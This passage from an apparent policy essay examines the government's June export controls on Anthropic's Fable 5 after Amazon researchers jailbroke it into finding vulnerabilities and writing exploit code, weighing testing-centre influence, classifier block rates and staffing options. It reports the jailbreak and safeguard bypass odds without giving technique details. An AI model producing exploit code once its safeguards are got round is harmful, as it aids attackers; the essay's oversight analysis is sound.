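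Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as much less serious. By the company's account, Amazon's prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

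If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach this conclusion, and the government has not published a result that confirms or contradicts it. The comparison also shows only that weaker models could do what Fable did in Amazon's examples, and the same trick might have got Fable to do harder things. A good tester would have run Amazon's prompts on older models and then tried the trick on tougher targets. With a working copy of the model, the first step might have taken a day or two.

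Whether anyone did this before the letter went out is not public. The centre had tested the model some days earlier, but the reports don't mention the jailbreak in connection with that test. Transformer relays a list, first reported by Politico, of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded:

- Lutnick
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent
- Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director
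- Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department
- three White House aides.

Nobody from the testing centre is on the list. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, apparently 15 June, three days after the models went offline.

Other accounts agree with parts of this. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* describes a 24-hour effort to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, including tense calls in which Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It relies on anonymous officials, perhaps the same ones who spoke to Politico, so its agreement with Politico adds little. Anthropic's statement is better evidence because it is on the record. It lists the offices the company dealt with over the previous ten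 weeks, including the Treasury, the cyber director's office and the Commerce Department with its testing centre. The centre was therefore in contact with the company during those weeks, even if it was not part of the decision.

The administration's own explanation was partly about Anthropic's behaviour. A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the problem, and claimed that Amodei could not be reached because he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

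Whoever is right about the retreat, the official's account suggests that the level of technical risk was only one reason for the order. Testers can't determine whether a company is cooperating in good faith, but they could have told Lutnick what the jailbreak let people do, and therefore how much a slow response mattered.

The government reversed itself in two steps, letting Anthropic give Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The only account of the testing centre's checks on the old and new safeguards still comes from Anthropic, and CyberScoop repeats it.

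Anthropic's statement says the new safeguard blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, while CyberScoop gives the company's figure as 99.9 per cent. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent at a 99 per cent block rate and about 10 per cent at 99.9 per cent. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. A one-page summary from the centre could have given the number of attempts and successes.

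Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. His letter to the company, which Reuters saw, also set conditions, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and the department kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement. Trump's June executive order created no licence for AI models. The export controls came close to one but did not settle what a developer had to show to get approval.

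The specialists may have mattered on 30 June but not on 12 June. The evidence that they did not matter on 12 June is moderately good. Transformer reports that the centre's tests had little influence, press accounts of the decision do not mention the centre, and its technical meetings came after the order. However, nobody outside the government knows what the centre had found. If its testers had told Lutnick that Fable was dangerous, the order may have followed their advice. Transformer's main funder also supports work on AI safety, so the site may be inclined to see a neglected testing centre as the problem, though it gives specific reasons for its view.

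The evidence that specialists mattered on 30 June is weaker than it looks, because Bessent and Susie Wiles were already pressing the Commerce Department to restore access. The centre's tests may have persuaded Lutnick, or they may have given him a respectable reason to do what he would have done anyway. A bad result would probably have made it much harder for him to lift the controls, so the specialists had real power to hinder the decision, even if they didn't prompt it.

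A similar dispute had begun with OpenAI, which delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The testing centre was only peripherally involved in that decision too, according to Transformer.

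### Borrowed staff, a permanent core or private auditors

Borrowing staff makes most sense for a body whose main job is to coordinate. Such a body needs many people who know how agencies and presidents work but only a few, perhaps two full-time specialists, who can read a test report. Borrowing also lets it quickly replace one detailee with another if concern shifts from hacking to biology, while a permanent office would have to recruit. OTA filled about two-fifths of its research posts with temporary staff, and even some of its critics thought its reports were careful.

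But the other three-fifths at OTA were regular researchers, who knew whom to invite, could tell a strong contractor from a weak one, and wrote the reports themselves. A body staffed entirely by borrowed people has nobody to do this when its staff change over. Specialists on a borrowed team that exists for only four months have almost no time to be useful unless they already know the work.

A larger permanent core has a smaller advantage in the formula than its supporters might expect. Four permanent specialists who stay five years and need four months to learn the job count as 3.7 effective specialists. Four technically strong detailees who each stay a year and need three months to learn count as 3.0. The better argument for permanent staff, which the formula leaves out, is that people who have tested several generations of models can tell whether a new score is surprising, and they don't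 need a good reference from anyone they are criticising. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its own expertise now.

One objection is that the specialists will not stay. If all four left for industry after 18 months, they would yield 3.1, about the same as the detailees, and take their institutional memory with them. That is a good reason to raise pay, though it may not be possible to raise it enough. Another objection is that having more specialists does not ensure that officials consult them. In June, the centre had a core of specialists, but senior officials appear to have made the first decision without much help from them. Doubling the core would not have put any of them on the calls with Amodei.

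I think the June case supports having a core more than it counts against one. Without the centre, Lutnick would have had only Anthropic's word that the new safeguards worked. But the case weakens the idea that hiring more people will be enough. A core also needs a regular way to get its findings to the signing official before the letter goes out.

Private auditing would solve the funding problem because developers would pay for the testing and auditors could match industry salaries. The number of testers could grow with the number of models, which two specialists at a coordination body could never keep up with. Private testers also make important findings. Amazon's researchers, not a government agency, wrote the report that led to the June order.

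Private firms are working on common standards too. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this would have helped officials on 12 June, when they had no agreed way to judge what Amazon had found.

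Someone still has to apply the scale. Anthropic rates Amazon's jailbreak as minor, while Amazon was worried enough to take its concerns about Anthropic's safety to the Treasury Secretary. The two companies are business partners and had the same evidence, but they seem to have read it very differently. An auditor whom Anthropic had chosen and paid would have had trouble convincing Lutnick either way, for much the same reason that Boeing's authorised engineers could not stand in for the FAA's.

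If auditors did the routine testing, the few government testers who checked them would need the model itself, preferably with its safeguards off. Anthropic has promised designated government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power and some of its engineers to work beside them. The access and computing power would help a small team a great deal. The engineers would help too, but because they would still work for Anthropic, the government's own testers would have to choose the tests and score the results.
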